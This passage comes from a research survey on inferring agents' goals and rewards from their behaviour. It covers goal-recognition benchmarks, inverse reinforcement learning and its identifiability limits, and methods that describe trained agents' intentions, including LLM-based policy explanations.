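GRAML became more accurate with more base goals and less accurate with more current goals. It may also fail in parts of the environment that no base goal covers. Its similarity scores do not have to add up to 1, so a low score for every goal could indicate that the true goal is missing, though the researchers did not test this.

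In their work on general dynamic goal recognition, Elhadad and Mirsky also train a goal-conditioned policy beforehand. Adding a new goal then takes very little work, because the observer just gives it to the policy and checks how well the policy predicts the actor's behaviour. They demonstrate this with continuous states and goals, and leave transfer between different domains to future work.

Shamir and colleagues designed their 2025 software library as a benchmark for such methods. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. Of its six recognisers, all but GRAQL and DRACO can adapt to new goals in a practical amount of time. Of those four, all but the version of GRAML with separate agents need an environment in which one policy can learn many goals. In each benchmark problem, the recogniser learns from base goals and then receives a list of three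 to nine new goals. The benchmark uses each listed goal in turn as the true goal, so the true goal is always on the list.

All these methods therefore make it easier to add a goal, but somebody still has to name it. In a 9-by-9 grid, an observer could list all 81 goals of the form "reach this cell". But if a goal can also be "reach any of these cells", the list grows to 2⁸¹ − 1 goals, or about 2.4 trillion trillion, and still leaves out goals such as patrolling the grid forever. WoRD can already handle any destination given its coordinates, and Anschel and Keren say the remaining obstacle is detecting new candidates. *GRAIL* likewise leaves unlisted goals to future work on detecting novelty and discovering goals.

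### Inferring a reward function instead

Inverse reinforcement learning does not require a list of possible goals. It searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, and that function can assign any number to any state. However, far too many reward functions would explain the same behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a known policy optimal. If the policy always takes action 1, the condition is

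(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ contain the transition probabilities for action 1 and action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an actor who follows the policy. The condition therefore means that the next state after action 1 must be, on average, at least as valuable as the next state after any other action.

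A reward of 0 everywhere always meets this condition, because no policy is then better than any other. An observer could therefore explain any behaviour by assuming that the actor doesn't care what happens.

More interesting rewards can also fit the observed behaviour. Suppose an actor in the five-cell corridor always walks right, and the episode ends on cell 5. A reward of 100 for reaching cell 5 is the obvious explanation, but walking right would also be optimal if the actor received an additional 21 for every arrival on cell 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, an actor on cell 4 would then get 99.5 from stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, slightly less than the 100 for going straight to cell 5. The two explanations predict different behaviour if somebody blocks cell 5. Under the first, the actor has no reason to go anywhere, while under the second it keeps returning to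 cell 4.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This rule selects a single reward function, but it may not be the actor's real one. A list of candidate goals also removes the ambiguity, simply by excluding all others. If the observer considers only two possibilities, a reward of 100 at the right end or a reward of 100 at the left end, one step is enough to tell them apart.

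### Preferences and mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the actor behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, examined what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an actor as a reward function, R, combined with a planner, p, which turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and different combinations can produce the same one. Two explanations of a cook who makes toast are:

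- The cook wants toast and always takes the best action for getting it.
- The cook wants to avoid toast and always takes the worst action for avoiding it.

If two cooks with different goals behave identically in every kitchen, further observation cannot tell them apart. A third cook might have no preferences and make toast out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot rule out the second and third explanations, absurd as they seem, by choosing the simplest one. A program for the second cook needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. A program for the third needs no reward function, only the policy itself. Both programs are about as short as the shortest one that fits the behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with separate descriptions of their preferences and their biases, is probably longer. The observer therefore has to assume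 something that the behaviour cannot show, such as that people seldom choose the worst available option.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. To get around the impossibility result, they either gave the program some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the actor was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network representing the planner was only approximate, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

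*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that the actor follows a kind of softmax policy. It proves that an observer can then recover the reward up to a constant by watching the actor pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. In the corridor, for example, blocking cell 5 would reveal whether the actor also likes cell 4. This solves Ng and Russell's problem but not Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the softmax assumption already rules out the cook who always takes the worst action.

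Some wrong assumptions distort the inferred reward more than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies how far an actor can depart from the observer's model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. If the observer is wrong about β in a softmax policy, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly. A wrong discount factor or transition function, however, can make the inferred reward seriously misleading.

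### Describing what a trained agent is doing

Someone who wants to check a trained agent may have no access to its network or its reward function. Several research groups have tried to describe such agents from their behaviour, but in each case people still supply much of the vocabulary.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. A person first chooses the facts that describe a state, such as what the agent is holding and whether the pot is full. A program then uses 1,500 observed episodes to build a graph of how often each action follows each state and which state results. The person also proposes desires. For example, "deliver soup" is defined as using the "interact" action while holding soup and facing the serving counter.

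The strength of an intention in a given state is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state of the path),

where the sum covers all paths from s to a state in which the agent could fulfil desire d, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. If the agent carries soup to the counter with probability 0.8 and then delivers it with probability 0.9, the intention is 0.72. The observer attributes an intention only if this number reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.

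When no desire reaches the threshold, the program leaves the behaviour unexplained. In one episode, it identified no intention for about 80 steps. The researchers found that the agent was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate. A person can use such gaps to think of desires missing from the list.

The researchers measured how often the agent had an attributed intention and how likely it was to fulfil one. One agent had an attributed intention 77 percent of the time and was 91 percent likely to fulfil it. Agents that specialised in delivering soup in another kitchen had one only about 15 percent of the time. High reliability alone is poor evidence of purpose, because an agent that acted at random also appeared to fulfil its intentions reliably, although it had an attributed intention less than 0.1 percent of the time.

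The formula measures what an agent will probably do, whether or not it is trying to. If someone added "burn the soup" to the list of desires, an agent that often burned soup by accident would appear to intend it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues guessed the desires from the rules of the game and checked them against the agents' later behaviour. They did not test whether the method could recover an intention that someone had deliberately given an agent.

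Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022), in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, describe a program that groups agents that seem to share an intention, without identifying what that intention is. A person supplies landmarks, which are informative places or states, such as the foot of a staircase. The program compares each agent's actions with those that usually lead to each landmark. If an agent's actions overlap by 60 percent with the route to the lift and by 20 percent with the route to the stairs, the program assigns probabilities of 0.75 to the lift and 0.25 to the stairs. A standard clustering algorithm groups agents with similar probabilities. The number of groups comes from the landmarks, and accuracy fell when the researchers set that number too high or too low.

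In one test, agents moved tiles around a grid and used the recogniser to find partners. They scored more points than agents working alone, but some tiles were too heavy for one agent, so much of the gain came from simply having a partner. A second test simulated people choosing between a lift and a staircase in a university building. The researchers compared their predictions with the simulated people's observed movements, but a choice between two routes to the first floor is little evidence of how well the method handles more complicated goals. The method also requires a full view of every agent's states and actions.

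Other descriptions leave out intentions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises which agents completed which tasks and in what order. People define the tasks in advance, and the program detects their completion from rewards and changes of state. If agent 1 does task A and then C, while agent 2 does B and then helps with C, the summary is a diagram with arrows from A and B to C. There is no arrow between A and B because neither agent's record shows which came first.

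The researchers proved that each diagram preserves the order of every agent's tasks. With nine agents and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, while a summary made by an older method had 534. The comparison is uneven because each diagram covers one episode and the older summary covers 100. The 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, with about 800 nodes in total.

In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the older summaries. The questions were about who could do a task, who was most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. The correct answers came from the agents' recorded behaviour, so the study did not test whether participants could infer a hidden goal. Two teams could produce the same diagram for different reasons.

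In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared their explanations with known intentions. They knew what each robot in their study was trying to do because they had written the simple programs that controlled it. The robots look for victims under rubble. "Search" robots explore every room before removing any rubble, while "Rescue" robots remove rubble as soon as they find it.

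The method first trains a decision tree to imitate the robot. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the robot has explored a certain room. The answers that lead to the robot's current action go into a prompt for a language model, along with a description of the environment and some examples, both written by people. If the questions are all about unexplored rooms and none are about rubble, the model can infer that the robot is exploring. The imitation step needs the robot's choices in new situations as well as a record of its past behaviour, so an outside observer could not always use the method.

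The hardest cases were states in which both kinds of robot would take the same next step. For "Search" robots in such states, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 percent of cases when given the decision tree. When given examples of the robot's states and actions instead, it never identified the strategy and classified the robot as a "Rescue" robot, presumably because that is what a rescue robot would normally do. A language model can thus behave as if it had its own list of likely goals, even when nobody has written one. Even with the decision tree, the model identified the particular goal, such as which room the robot was heading for, in only 35 percent of these cases. Each figure is based on 20 examples, and the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistake.

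In a study, 29 participants predicted the robot's next action much better with the decision-tree explanations than with explanations based on raw examples, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. But they did not significantly prefer the decision-tree explanations to the example-based ones, and they could not reliably detect false statements in either. Some knew that an explanation did not match the robot's strategy but still liked it, because it could have been true of a different robot.
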